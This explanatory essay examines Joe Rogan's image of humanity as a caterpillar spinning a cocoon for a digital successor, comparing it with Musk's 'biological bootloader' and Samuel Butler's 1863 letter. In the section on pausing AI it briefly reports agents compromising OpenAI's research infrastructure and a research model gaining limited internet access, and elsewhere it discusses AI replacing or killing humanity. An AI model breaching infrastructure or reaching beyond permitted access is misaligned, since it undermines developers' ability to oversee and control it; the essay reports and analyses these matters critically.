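# Joe Rogan's claim that humans are a caterpillar making the next life form

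## What Rogan said, and when

Joe Rogan is an American comedian who hosts *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast of long, loosely structured interviews. He previously worked on the television shows *NewsRadio* and *Fear Factor*, and he calls himself a "cage-fighting commentator" and a "dirty stand-up comedian", according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Science vs. Joe Rogan*. On several episodes of his podcast, he has compared humanity to a caterpillar spinning a cocoon without knowing why, meaning that people are unknowingly building something from which a digital life form will emerge.

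Ettinger, in *‘Even Joe Rogan couldn’t go along with it’*, reported that one episode of Rogan's show drew 5 million views on YouTube in three days. Rowe (2025), in TIME, credited Rogan's conversations with influencing markets and elections. Rogan claims no expertise. "We're professional fools," he said of comedians in December 2025, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post, and he added that he did not care if people took him for a moron.

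The life form Rogan describes is roughly what AI researchers call digital superintelligence, software that outperforms humans at practically every cognitive task. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from harming people), explained the gap between humans and such software to Rogan by comparing humans to squirrels. No group of squirrels could work out how to control humans, he said, however many acorns it had. The definition of superintelligence covers only ability. Yampolskiy treats sentience, the capacity to have experiences, as a separate issue that safety researchers usually leave aside. Rogan, however, calls what is coming "digital life", "artificial life" and "artificial God", and has described it as having "sentience and creativity". He is therefore predicting more than superintelligence, since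 a program might beat people at every intellectual task without being alive or feeling anything.

### The dated record

The earliest and fullest use found comes from Rogan's interview with Tucker Carlson, the political commentator and former Fox News host. The Christian Post's *6 highlights from Joe Rogan's interview with Tucker Carlson* (2024) dates the episode to April 19, 2024, and Rogan's listing for *The Joe Rogan Experience* numbers it 2138. All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns* quotes Rogan as saying, "My belief is that biological intelligent life is essentially a caterpillar." He said the caterpillar is making a cocoon and "doesn't even know why it's doing it". He said the cocoon will "give birth to a new life form", and he thought this was closer "than most people would want to admit".

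Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson Completely Dismisses Darwin’s Theory of Evolution* reports an exchange from the same conversation in which Carlson wanted to bomb the data centers and asked why that was crazy. Rogan answered that it wasn't "if you think that human beings are the end of this evolutionary chain", which he evidently does not. Biles (2024), in *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI*, adds that Rogan had already remarked that only humans think humans are important.

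Rogan probably had the idea before April 2024. In 2018 he raised a related idea with Elon Musk, using ants instead of a caterpillar. When he used the caterpillar image with Yampolskiy in episode 2345, on July 3, 2025, he said he had "talked about this before".

Rogan approached the idea twice in the Yampolskiy interview. About sixteen minutes in, according to Speak AI's *#2345*, a machine transcript, he asked whether Yampolskiy had considered that "this is the role of the human race", and that all through the cosmos, curious creatures who love innovation end up making something better. Yampolskiy said he had, and that many people think it answers the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why so large a universe shows no sign of other civilizations. He also mentioned a group who expect superintelligence to arrive whatever anyone does and who discuss what a worthy successor to humanity would be like,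 including whether it should enjoy art and poetry and spread them through the universe. "I don't wanna give up yet," Yampolskiy said, and he was not ready to consider whether the "killers of my family and everyone will like poetry". Rogan objected that poetry only ever mattered to people and means nothing to a flower. Yampolskiy replied that once all the humans are dead, he does not care what their successors enjoy.

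Rogan raised the caterpillar comparison about fifty-five minutes into the conversation, while the two men were discussing whether suffering exists to push people into improving the world. He imagined an observer from another planet trying to work out what humans do, who would notice that they never stop making better things. Rogan then asked whether humans were a bee making a beehive, or a caterpillar making a cocoon that "the electronic butterfly is gonna fly out of". He said he would assume so if he "wasn't completely connected to being a human being".

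"It's hard to define better," Yampolskiy replied. "You're saying smarter?" He then asked whether a world without extreme pain would also be better. His question about "smarter" is a good one to ask of the caterpillar claim, because improvements in computers show at most that machines are getting smarter, and someone still has to argue that smarter is better. Rogan responded to the point about pain but not to the one about defining "better".

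Ten minutes later, Yampolskiy returned to the imagined outsider unprompted. He said many people now try to zoom out and reason as though they had no attachment to their own species, and that from that perspective creating superintelligence can look like the thing that matters. He declined to do the same, saying, "I'm biased for humans. This is the last bias you're still allowed to have." They had also been discussing whether the world is a computer program, and Rogan told him that this must be Yampolskiy's role in the simulation.

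Rogan liked the idea as a solution to the Fermi paradox, reasoning that a civilization that had moved into "some sort of a digital architecture" would have no need to travel and so would never visit anyone. Yampolskiy said a superintelligence might want more resources and seize other galaxies to turn them into computing hardware. People on Earth should then see a wall of that hardware coming toward them. He acknowledged, "But we don't see it. So maybe I'm wrong."

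Rogan returned to the image at the end of episode 2428, with Michael P. Masters, a biological anthropologist who thinks that some UFOs carry human descendants traveling back through time. The Singju Post and TheTVDB's episode database entry *#2428* (2025) both date the episode to December 18, 2025. Rogan had been saying that humanity has a task and that the love of material goods keeps people working at it. "We're just the propagators," Masters said. "Exactly," Rogan said. "We're the bees. We make the hive." He then called humans "the electronic caterpillar", busy with a little cocoon and unaware of what they were doing, and said "we're turning into some sort of a butterfly, some sort of a superior being".

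By this time it was evidently a stock phrase of his. He had stated it to Carlson as a belief, put it to Yampolskiy as a question, and used it with Masters as a name for people. In July he had suggested that the same process happens all over the cosmos, but in December he speculated that "perhaps this process doesn't go on everywhere", and that wiser beings elsewhere may have seen the danger and decided never to build AI.

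The exact wording of some quotations is uncertain. Many transcripts of the show are machine-made, and the one from Speak AI has obvious errors, such as "ai" where Rogan said "like" or "life", and "a war of his successor" for Yampolskiy's "worthy successor". A more serious error in the same passage is harder to spot: Yampolskiy describes people who say "We can control it", although the sense plainly requires "can't". The electronic butterfly quotation comes only from this transcript. The Carlson quotation comes only from All Israel News, since Mediaite and Biles covered the conversation without repeating the line.

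The Masters passage is slightly better supported. Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan*, a report on the episode, prints the same words about turning into a butterfly, though it softens an expletive to "what the heck" and merges two of Rogan's sentences about humanity's task. It may have copied a transcript. Still, the most important difference in wording is between "give birth to" and "turning into", and a transcriber is unlikely to mishear the first as the second.

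### Becoming the butterfly, or being left behind

The caterpillar claim could mean that humans themselves become the new being, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly (the transformation reading), or that they produce a separate being that takes their place (the replacement reading). Under the first reading, listeners can look forward to becoming the new being. Under the second, Rogan is predicting the end of the human race, or at least of its importance.

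The biology of caterpillars supports reading the metaphor as transformation, because the animal that leaves a cocoon is the one that spun it, and spinning it serves that animal's own future. Rogan's wording to Carlson fits this reading less well. He spoke of the cocoon giving birth, and a child is a different individual from its parent. He also described the caterpillar as "biological intelligent life" and what emerges as made of something else. Biles understood Rogan to mean replacement, and described his view as one common among futurists, in which AI becomes a life form, evolves and supplants humanity.

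In the July version, something flies out of the cocoon, but Rogan did not say whether humans would survive as part of it. The beehive he also mentioned doesn't settle the question, since bees neither turn into their hive nor die out when they finish it. Bees and caterpillars both build by instinct, without a plan, and that may be all Rogan meant by the comparisons. Yampolskiy, however, had no doubt that they were discussing AI that kills people.

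Rogan's words to Masters, "we're turning into", explicitly describe a transformation, and Masters's thesis is that humans will change into something that looks like an alien. Rogan had spent part of the episode on ways this could happen: bodies growing weaker, artificial wombs, genetic engineering, a single shared mind, and brain implants from Musk's company Neuralink, which Musk has told him will let people talk without words. After two hours of listing such changes, he may well have meant "we" literally. Yet within a couple of minutes he was explaining why a sensible species would refuse to build AI at all. He imagined these cautious beings concluding, "It'll remove us," and pictured humans making a digital God that "controls us now", both of which treat AI as something separate from humans.

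Rogan has not chosen between the readings, and any one of his verbs is weak evidence, because he talks for hours without notes and his image changes with whomever he is talking to. Replacement does fit more of what he has said. In two of the three versions, something comes out of the cocoon with no hint that it used to be human, and in the third he moves toward replacement almost as soon as he has finished the sentence.

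In all three versions, Rogan predicts that AI will succeed humans in some fashion. He also repeatedly suggests that producing it is what humans are for, and his language grew firmer over time. He told Carlson only that the caterpillar doesn't know why it spins. With Yampolskiy he spoke of a "role" and an "ultimate purpose", and with Masters of "our task". The prediction could be true without the claim about purpose, and vice versa. He doesn't say in any of the three passages that the succession would be good. The closest he comes is "superior being", which describes rank. In the Yampolskiy episode he also called what the AI companies are building a "monster".

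Rogan also describes the task in religious terms. He told Carlson that AI at some point "essentially becomes a god", and he told Bob Lazar, known for his stories about captured alien craft, that "we're making a digital god", according to Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan on AI*. He went furthest with Yampolskiy, saying that perhaps God was bored and made animals that can solve problems so that they would in turn create God. Perhaps the return of Jesus is real, he added, but readers of the old texts have misunderstood it, and humans are going to give birth to him, "and a virgin birth at that". Rogan admitted that this worried him. By the end of 2025 he had shortened the idea to one question, which The Irish Times' *You don’t think Jesus Christ could return as AI?* (2025) quotes: "And what is more virgin than a computer?" He asked it on another host's show. Blaze Media reported that he qualified the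 idea there and that the host still did not accept it. This version fits neither reading of the caterpillar, because the returning Jesus he described there is a loving and powerful person who "gives us advice and can show us how to live", which assumes that humans still exist.

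## The argument behind the image, step by step

Rogan has never set out his reasoning in steps, but he has repeated the parts of it often. He gave most of them to Musk in 2018 and to Masters in 2025, and he spoke of a superior life form to the writer Michael Pollan. Together they make this argument:

1. People have a drive to want newer and better things.
2. This drive keeps technology advancing, and people will not stop it.
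3. The advance leads to AI that improves itself.
4. Such AI would be a superior life form.
5. So producing it is what humans are for.

### Wanting better stuff

"Materialism ensures technological innovation," Rogan told Masters, according to Calf Kicker. Rogan thinks the wish for a newer phone or a bigger house, which people usually treat as shallow, pays for the next round of engineering without the shopper noticing. Years earlier, in his 2018 interview with Musk, he said that "everything has to be newer and better" and that the wish seems "built into us", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

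Premise 1 describes modern consumers well enough, but the claim that this drive is "built into us" is harder to defend. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time tools changed so slowly that people would have seen little improvement in their lifetimes. Foragers who frequently move camp also have good reason to own very little, since they have to carry it. If the drive is innate, it produced constant innovation only after people had developed markets, science and manufacturing. Rogan doesn't need it to be innate to predict what rich societies will do next, but he does for premise 5, which is about humans in general.

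### Who is pushing, and whether anyone can brake

The graphics chip is the best evidence for the first half of premise 2. People who wanted better-looking video games paid for decades of improvement in these chips, and in 2012 researchers used two gaming cards to train the neural network that set off the current boom in AI. The gamers contributed to AI without meaning to, almost exactly as Rogan describes.

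Consumer demand explains less about the most advanced AI today. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and argued that if careful companies refused to build AI, they might leave it to authoritarian powers. Musk told Rogan in 2018 that people would use AI as a weapon, and governments buy weapons for reasons other than wanting the latest model. AI companies are also heavy users of their own products. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

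It is hard to say how much each pressure contributes, because investors are partly betting on future consumers. Rogan could stretch "materialism" to cover an investor's wish to get rich, but not easily to cover one state's fear of another. The difference matters for the second half of the premise, because a handful of companies and governments can make an agreement, while nobody can talk billions of people out of wanting nicer things.

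Rogan told Musk that it "doesn't seem possible that people are going to pump the brakes". Musk replied that he had spent years trying to persuade people to slow and regulate AI, and that this was "futile". He compared AI to cars, whose makers fought seat belt rules for more than a decade even though the evidence for seat belts was obvious.

In 2026 some of the companies did pause or delay training. After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported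 on November 30 that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model, though no incident had forced it to. According to Amodei's account, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

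The delay probably set back dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

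Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal with the same group's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days, if the company keeps to it throughout. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

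OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes something similar inside the company. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

Rogan was therefore wrong that nobody would slow down, but closer to right about how little difference it would make. But these were short pauses by single companies that intended to resume. Amodei opposes a general halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. It is fair to say that people have not stopped, but until governments have tried something of that kind, the claim that they will not stop is a guess.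 Rogan's own remark that wiser beings elsewhere may have decided never to build AI also counts against the premise, at least as a rule about intelligent species.

### AI that improves AI

Premise 3 sounded like science fiction when Rogan discussed it with Musk in 2018, but a good deal of evidence now supports it. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes also reports that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

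Anthropic used a slightly different measure, the share of its AI research and development in which its model Claude did most of a task under supervision, working from a broad instruction. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

AI can complete tasks without speeding up AI progress, so the most useful evidence comes from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, though this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Lorica's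 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

Rogan imagined going further, to a system that improves itself and gets through "thousands of years of innovation very, very quickly". Amodei distinguishes ordinary uses of AI in AI research, which go back years, from "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), where a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. At OpenAI, people still decide what to work on and which results to pursue, and in September planning made up only a minimal part of the agents' output.

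That may be changing too. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed in interviews, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the bottleneck, whereas METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Premise 3 is the best supported of the five, though humans are still part of the process.

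### Whether it would be alive

Rogan put premise 4 to Pollan conditionally. He said that if AI systems became sentient and autonomous, could create better versions of themselves, and had to do so to survive, "I could see it becoming the superior life form", according to Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan Accuses Tech Executives Of Claiming AI May Be Conscious*.

Biologists have no single agreed definition of life. Textbooks usually give a list of features instead, and present AI systems have some of them.

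| What biologists usually require | Whether AI systems have it |
|---|---|
| A body made of one or more cells | No |
| Metabolism: taking in matter and energy and using them to build and maintain itself | No. Data centers use a great deal of energy, but people build and repair them |
| Homeostasis: keeping internal conditions steady | Partly, through cooling and control systems that people install |
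| Growth and development | Partly. Training changes a model greatly, but a company runs the training |
| Response to surroundings | Yes |
| Reproduction, with offspring that inherit features | Partly. Copying a model is easy, but a copy needs chips that it can't make |
| Evolution by natural selection | Partly. Developers keep some versions and drop others, which is closer to breeding |

Software can do better on the last two rows than current AI products do. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves with random errors and competed for processor time. Parasites soon evolved. These programs were too short to reproduce alone, so they used their neighbors' copying instructions. Some researchers were ready to call this life.

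A well-known definition of life, which NASA uses, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". AI isn't chemical, but that requirement may reflect only the kind of life we know. "Self-sustaining" is the more serious problem. If every human vanished tomorrow, data centers would run only until something broke, and no one would make new chips. For AI to outlast humans, as the replacement reading requires, it would need control of mines, factories and power stations, which depends on robots and industry as well as more intelligent software.

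Sentience, which Rogan includes in his conditions, is not on the biologists' list. Bacteria are alive though few people think they feel anything, and an AI could conceivably have experiences without being alive. "Superior" has no biological meaning beyond being better at some particular thing, since evolution produces no ranking of species. The prediction that AI will succeed humans requires only that it will outperform them and be able to keep itself going. Calling AI a life form mostly makes the change sound as natural as a birth.

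### From outcome to purpose

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, premise 5 doesn't follow, because things have many effects that aren't their purpose. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but nobody thinks hearts exist to make it.

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a way to tell a trait's function from its side effects, and many philosophers of biology have since developed it. On this view, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. Hearts are there because pumping blood, not thumping, helped earlier animals survive and pass on the genes for making hearts.

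The caterpillar passes this test. It doesn't know why it spins, as Rogan says, but there is a reason. Caterpillars that spun good cocoons were more likely to survive the weeks when they couldn't run away. Cocoon-spinning spread because the adults that emerged had offspring that spun too.

Human acquisitiveness can't have evolved in that way to produce AI. If natural selection favored people who wanted more and better things, it did so because of what they gained at the time, such as stored food, sharper tools, status and surviving children. AI didn't exist, so it couldn't affect who survived. Natural selection can't favor a trait because of something that will happen a hundred thousand years later.

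A moth circling a porch light is a better comparison than a caterpillar. Evidence suggests that flying insects tilt their backs toward the brightest part of their surroundings. For millions of years that was the sky, so the reflex kept them upright, but near a lamp it traps them. Moths reliably circle lamps by instinct, without knowing why, even though doing so isn't their purpose.

Rogan could reply with another account of function, which the philosopher Robert Cummins set out in 1975. It defines a part's function by what the part contributes to a larger system, regardless of its history. If the system is a planet that produces AI, then humans certainly contribute. But one can equally treat it as a planet that produces landfill or chickens, and humans would then have those purposes as well. This account therefore supports Rogan's conclusion only if he decides beforehand that AI is the product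 that matters.

Producing AI could also be humanity's purpose because someone intended it, as a hammer has a purpose because its maker had one in mind. Rogan has suggested both that God made humans to create God and that unknown influences in the distant past shaped human nature. If either were true, premise 5 could be true as well, but the evidence for it would have to be about the designer, and the observations about phones and cars would add very little. AI companies do have this kind of purpose, because investors fund them to produce AI, but they employ a tiny part of humanity.

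### What metamorphosis actually involves

The adult that leaves a cocoon is the same individual as the caterpillar and has the same genome. Different genes are active at different stages, much as in human babies and adults, though the change is far more drastic. National Geographic's *Moths remember what they learn as caterpillars* explains that metamorphosis is an advantage because the young and adults live so differently that they don't compete with each other.

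The transformation reading would be weaker than it looks if, as many people believe, the caterpillar dissolved completely and a new animal formed from the soup. Little of the caterpillar except its genes and raw materials would get through. Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008), in *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, tested whether a memory could survive metamorphosis. They taught caterpillars of the tobacco hornworm, a moth, to dislike the smell of ethyl acetate, a solvent. Eight times in one day, they exposed the caterpillars to ten seconds of the smell, then ten seconds of the smell with a mild electric shock. They then put each caterpillar into a dark Y-shaped chamber, with scented air in one arm and plain air in the other, and gave it ten minutes to choose.

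Seventy-eight percent of the 41 trained caterpillars chose plain air. About a month later, after metamorphosis, the researchers tested 27 adult moths from the same group, and 77 percent still chose it. Caterpillars that had received only the smell, only the shock, or neither showed no preference at either age. To test whether traces of the solvent on the pupa might explain the result, the researchers washed the pupae of trained caterpillars, and the adults still avoided the smell. They also put scented gel on the pupae of untrained caterpillars, and those adults did not learn to avoid the smell.

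Caterpillars trained earlier, in the third of their five larval stages, remembered the training in the fifth stage but not as moths, although Blackiston and colleagues tested only 15 of these moths. They suggest that later memories are stored in a part of the brain that forms late and survives metamorphosis intact, while the connections that hold earlier memories get pruned. They inferred this from fruit fly research and did not observe it in their moths.

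A moth keeps its genome and at least one thing it learned as a caterpillar, whereas a digital successor would have no human genome. AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they inherit something from humanity, but no person survives in them with their own memories. The transformation reading would match the biology only if particular people continued in the new form, which current AI development does not attempt.

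The adult also lays eggs, which become caterpillars. Rogan's image leaves out this part of the cycle, but it gives the cocoon its function, because a gene for spinning reaches the next generation only if the adult breeds. For humanity to resemble the caterpillar in this respect, AI would have to produce more humans, who would produce more AI, over many generations.

Rogan also gets the entomology slightly wrong when he has an electronic butterfly emerge from a cocoon. Most butterflies form a chrysalis, a hardened case with no silk wrapping. Moths typically do spin cocoons, though the tobacco hornworm burrows into the soil instead. The mistake doesn't affect his argument.

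The image of a parent and child fits the replacement reading better than the caterpillar does, and Rogan's phrase "give birth to" already suggests it. Parents usually live for decades alongside their children, so this image supports a gentle kind of replacement, in which humans grow old next to something that outlasts them. But it also assumes that the child takes after its parents and has some attachment to them, which nobody can take for granted with AI.

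The harsher image comes from the parasitic wasp *Cotesia glomerata*, which lays its eggs inside the caterpillars of cabbage white butterflies. The wasp larvae feed on the living caterpillar, then chew out through its skin and spin cocoons next to it. In the large white butterfly, the dying caterpillar often stays and spins a web of silk over the wasps' cocoons. This caterpillar works on a cocoon without knowing why, and a different species flies out. The spinning benefits the wasps, and it probably evolved because wasps whose hosts behaved this way left more offspring. Humans differ from that caterpillar in at least one important way, because no other species planted AI in them and the people building it can read the forecasts.

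## Musk's "biological bootloader" and older versions of the idea

When a computer starts, its working memory is empty and the operating system is still in storage. A bootloader is a small program that copies the core of the operating system into memory, starts it and hands over control. Arena's *The Silicon Man* explains that the bootloader is then inactive but not necessarily deleted. Most computers keep it because they need it to restart.

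Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI, has long compared humanity to a bootloader. In a 2019 debate with Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, he described a bootloader as the minimum code a computer needs to start. "You couldn't evolve silicon circuits," he said, according to NextShark's *Elon Musk Faces Off With Jack Ma in Debate*, so biology had to come first. Rogan's caterpillar comparison doesn't explain why humans come before the machines. But Musk's comparison understates what people do, because they are writing the software that may succeed them, while a bootloader only starts an operating system that someone else wrote.

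### From a fear to a forecast

The earliest use of the phrase found is in a post by Musk from August 3, 2014. He had just recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, and had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a follow-up reported by IBTimes UK, he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. Unfortunately ..."

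Some press reports, such as Telecom Live's *Elon Musk warns again*, date the phrase to 2019. The mistake probably comes from the debate with Ma in Shanghai on August 29, 2019 (TechCentral, *Musk, Ma square off on AI, Mars and the end of civilisation*, 2019). But the Spanish blogger Alvy had translated the 2014 post and linked to it in *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015), more than four years earlier.

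Musk presented the idea to Rogan in 2018 as a description of what was happening. On April 2, 2025, he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He had made much the same forecast in 2014, when he called it "increasingly probable", but in 2025 he left out the words "hope", "just" and "unfortunately".

Readers disagreed about Musk's attitude. The Federalist's *Why Transhumanists Like Elon Musk Can Never Be Conservative* (2025) objected that humanity is much more than a bootloader, and took the post as evidence that Musk was at odds with conservative culture. Arena read the post as resigned, but also saw something like awe in it. Musk expresses no regret in the post, but it is too short to show whether he approves.

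In October 2026 IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had recast the warning to allow that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he was still worried about safety. Two months later an interviewer asked him whether being the bootloader would be a tragedy or a law of nature. According to a Chinese translation of the interview, Huxiu's *马斯克在《编码上帝》访谈中称人类或为超级AI启动程序，并回顾与拉里·佩奇决裂* (2026), Musk expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But he said humans should stay as a last line of safety, because they have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth, while nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is.

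Musk had made this argument before the 2025 post, in an interview that China Heritage's *Contra Trump* quotes. He expected that less than 1 percent of intelligence would eventually be biological, but he worried that AI might be "brittle", because circuit boards "don't do well just out in the elements". He thought humans could therefore serve as a "backstop". This fits the bootloader comparison, since computers keep their bootloaders in case the system crashes and has to restart. But it is a reason to keep humans only while the machines are fragile. It also requires only enough people to restart the machines, and doesn't address how those people would live.

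### The ants and the bootloader

Musk appeared on episode 1169 of Rogan's podcast, which streamed on September 7, 2018. Rogan said Musk's warnings about AI were frightening and asked whether it was still one of his main worries. Musk said it worried him less than it used to, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said AI was not necessarily bad, but it would definitely be outside human control.

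Musk also described companies and social networks as collectives of people and machines. He said everyone who uses Google's search engine is like a leaf on a big tree, feeding it questions and answers. Rogan then said he had been thinking a lot for the last few years about his idea that an instinctive materialism drives technology. He thought people had a job to do, "just like the ants build the anthill".

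"Yes," Musk said, adding that he had made a similar remark years earlier and that "it feels like we are the biological bootloader for AI." He said people were building greater and greater intelligence and would eventually account for a very small percentage of it. The website organism.earth, which collects quotations from the episode, prints the bootloader line without "it feels like", so it is unclear how firmly he put it.

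Musk agreed with Rogan, but Rogan was explaining why people keep building, while Musk was describing how little of the world's intelligence would be human afterward. The ants also keep living in their anthill, which suggests a much better future for the builders than a bootloader does.

Rogan next asked what had made Musk fatalistic. Musk blamed his failed campaign for regulation. Later in the conversation he listed those he had warned, including President Obama, members of Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors. He had suggested that the government set up a committee to understand AI before writing rules. He said the outcome "could be terrible and it could be great."

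Rogan then asked whether people would merge with the technology or whether it would "replace us". Musk answered that merging was "probably the best for us", and added, "If you can't beat it, join it." When Rogan later compared humans to a caterpillar, he left open which of the two would happen.

Rogan said he had often wondered whether "our ultimate goal is to give birth to some new thing". He thought this might explain why people are obsessed with technology that doesn't seem to make them happier. More than five years later he used almost the same words with Tucker Carlson, this time to talk about a cocoon.

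The conversation doesn't show that either man took his idea from the other. Both said they had held their ideas for a long time. Musk's 2014 post confirms his account, but there is only Rogan's word for his own. Rogan also said he had read several interviews in which Musk discussed the danger of AI, so he could have come across the bootloader idea before Musk came on the show.

### Musk's case for merger

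*Cyborg Future?*, a Space.com report, describes Musk calling for a "merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" at a summit in Dubai in February 2017. He later gave Rogan a fuller argument, which starts from the brain. The limbic system, roughly the part that handles emotions and drives, works with the cortex, which does the thinking. The cortex is far more intelligent, but Musk thinks it spends most of its effort trying to satisfy the limbic system. He said he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either.

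Musk argued that AI could become a third layer that serves the cortex and the limbic system, as the cortex serves the limbic system. People already have a crude version of this in their phones, but they type with their thumbs, a connection Musk compared to a "tiny straw". Neuralink's implants were meant to widen the connection enough that the AI would not in effect act on its own. If billions of people joined in, the future would reflect the sum of what they wanted.

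He described the alternative that November in a television interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*. Humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, he said, and AI might do the same to humans. He also wanted to stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence. The implant would be a chip with tiny wires, and he thought the goal was "probably on the order of a decade" away. People with paralysis have since used Neuralink implants to control computers, but that is still a long way from thinking jointly with an AI.

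The argument is weakest where it moves from a fast connection to a shared purpose. A cortex and a limbic system belong to one body, and they evolved together because a body whose cortex ignored hunger and fear would soon die. An AI in a data center doesn't depend on its user's body. A faster connection would carry influence in both directions, so it could also give the AI more control over the person.

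The human part of a merged mind would be tiny by Musk's own numbers. He argues that it could still direct the more intelligent part, as the limbic system already directs the cortex. But someone would still have to build AI that serves people in this way, which safety researchers have been trying to do without implants.

Huxiu reports that in the December 2026 interview, the science-fiction future Musk liked best was the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs act as friendly guardians and help people flourish. Those AIs are separate beings, so humans survive alongside something greater rather than merging with it.

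### How the two images differ

The caterpillar and the bootloader both come before something more powerful, but they differ in what happens to the earlier stage.

| | Caterpillar | Bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Does the earlier stage survive? | Only as the adult insect | Usually, but it sits idle |
| Does it become the later stage? | Yes | No |
| Does it know what it is doing? | No | No, though the person who wrote it did |
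| Does the image imply approval? | It hints at it, because people admire butterflies | No, and it makes humans sound minor |

Musk's image implies replacement more clearly than Rogan's does, because a bootloader starts the operating system without becoming it. The idea that humans will merge with machines therefore fits Rogan's image but not Musk's, since the caterpillar and the butterfly are the same individual at different stages.

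On the third point, ignorance, neither comparison fits the people who make it. Musk warned about the bootloader in 2014 and later founded an AI company, xAI, so he can hardly be building in ignorance. The image better fits a shopper who upgrades a phone every two years and never thinks about what the money funds.

Whether Rogan and Musk approve is harder to judge, because it depends on tone. Rogan's butterfly sounds like good news even in an episode where he calls the AI companies' product a "monster". Musk's phrase sounds like bad news, and it took him years to present it as a possible success. The bootloader metaphor itself doesn't imply that the successor is good or bad, since a bootloader can start either a terrible operating system or an excellent one.

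### Butler, McLuhan and Moravec

The idea that people are building their own successors is much older than Musk's or Rogan's version. Gigaom's *AI Minute* connects Musk's 2014 post to a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler wrote the letter after reading Darwin, and a Christchurch newspaper published it on June 13, 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius.

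In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler traced machinery from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time, and noticed that it had developed far faster than animals or plants. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. The compact watch, for example, developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he concluded. Rogan's argument about materialism is similar, but Butler explained more carefully how people's wants could shape machines without anyone planning the result.

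Butler expected machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need them for food, repairs and reproduction. He saw that this protection might not last, because machines might one day reproduce without help, and people were already working toward that, since "man's interest lies in that direction". Musk's backstop, more than 160 years later, has the same weakness.

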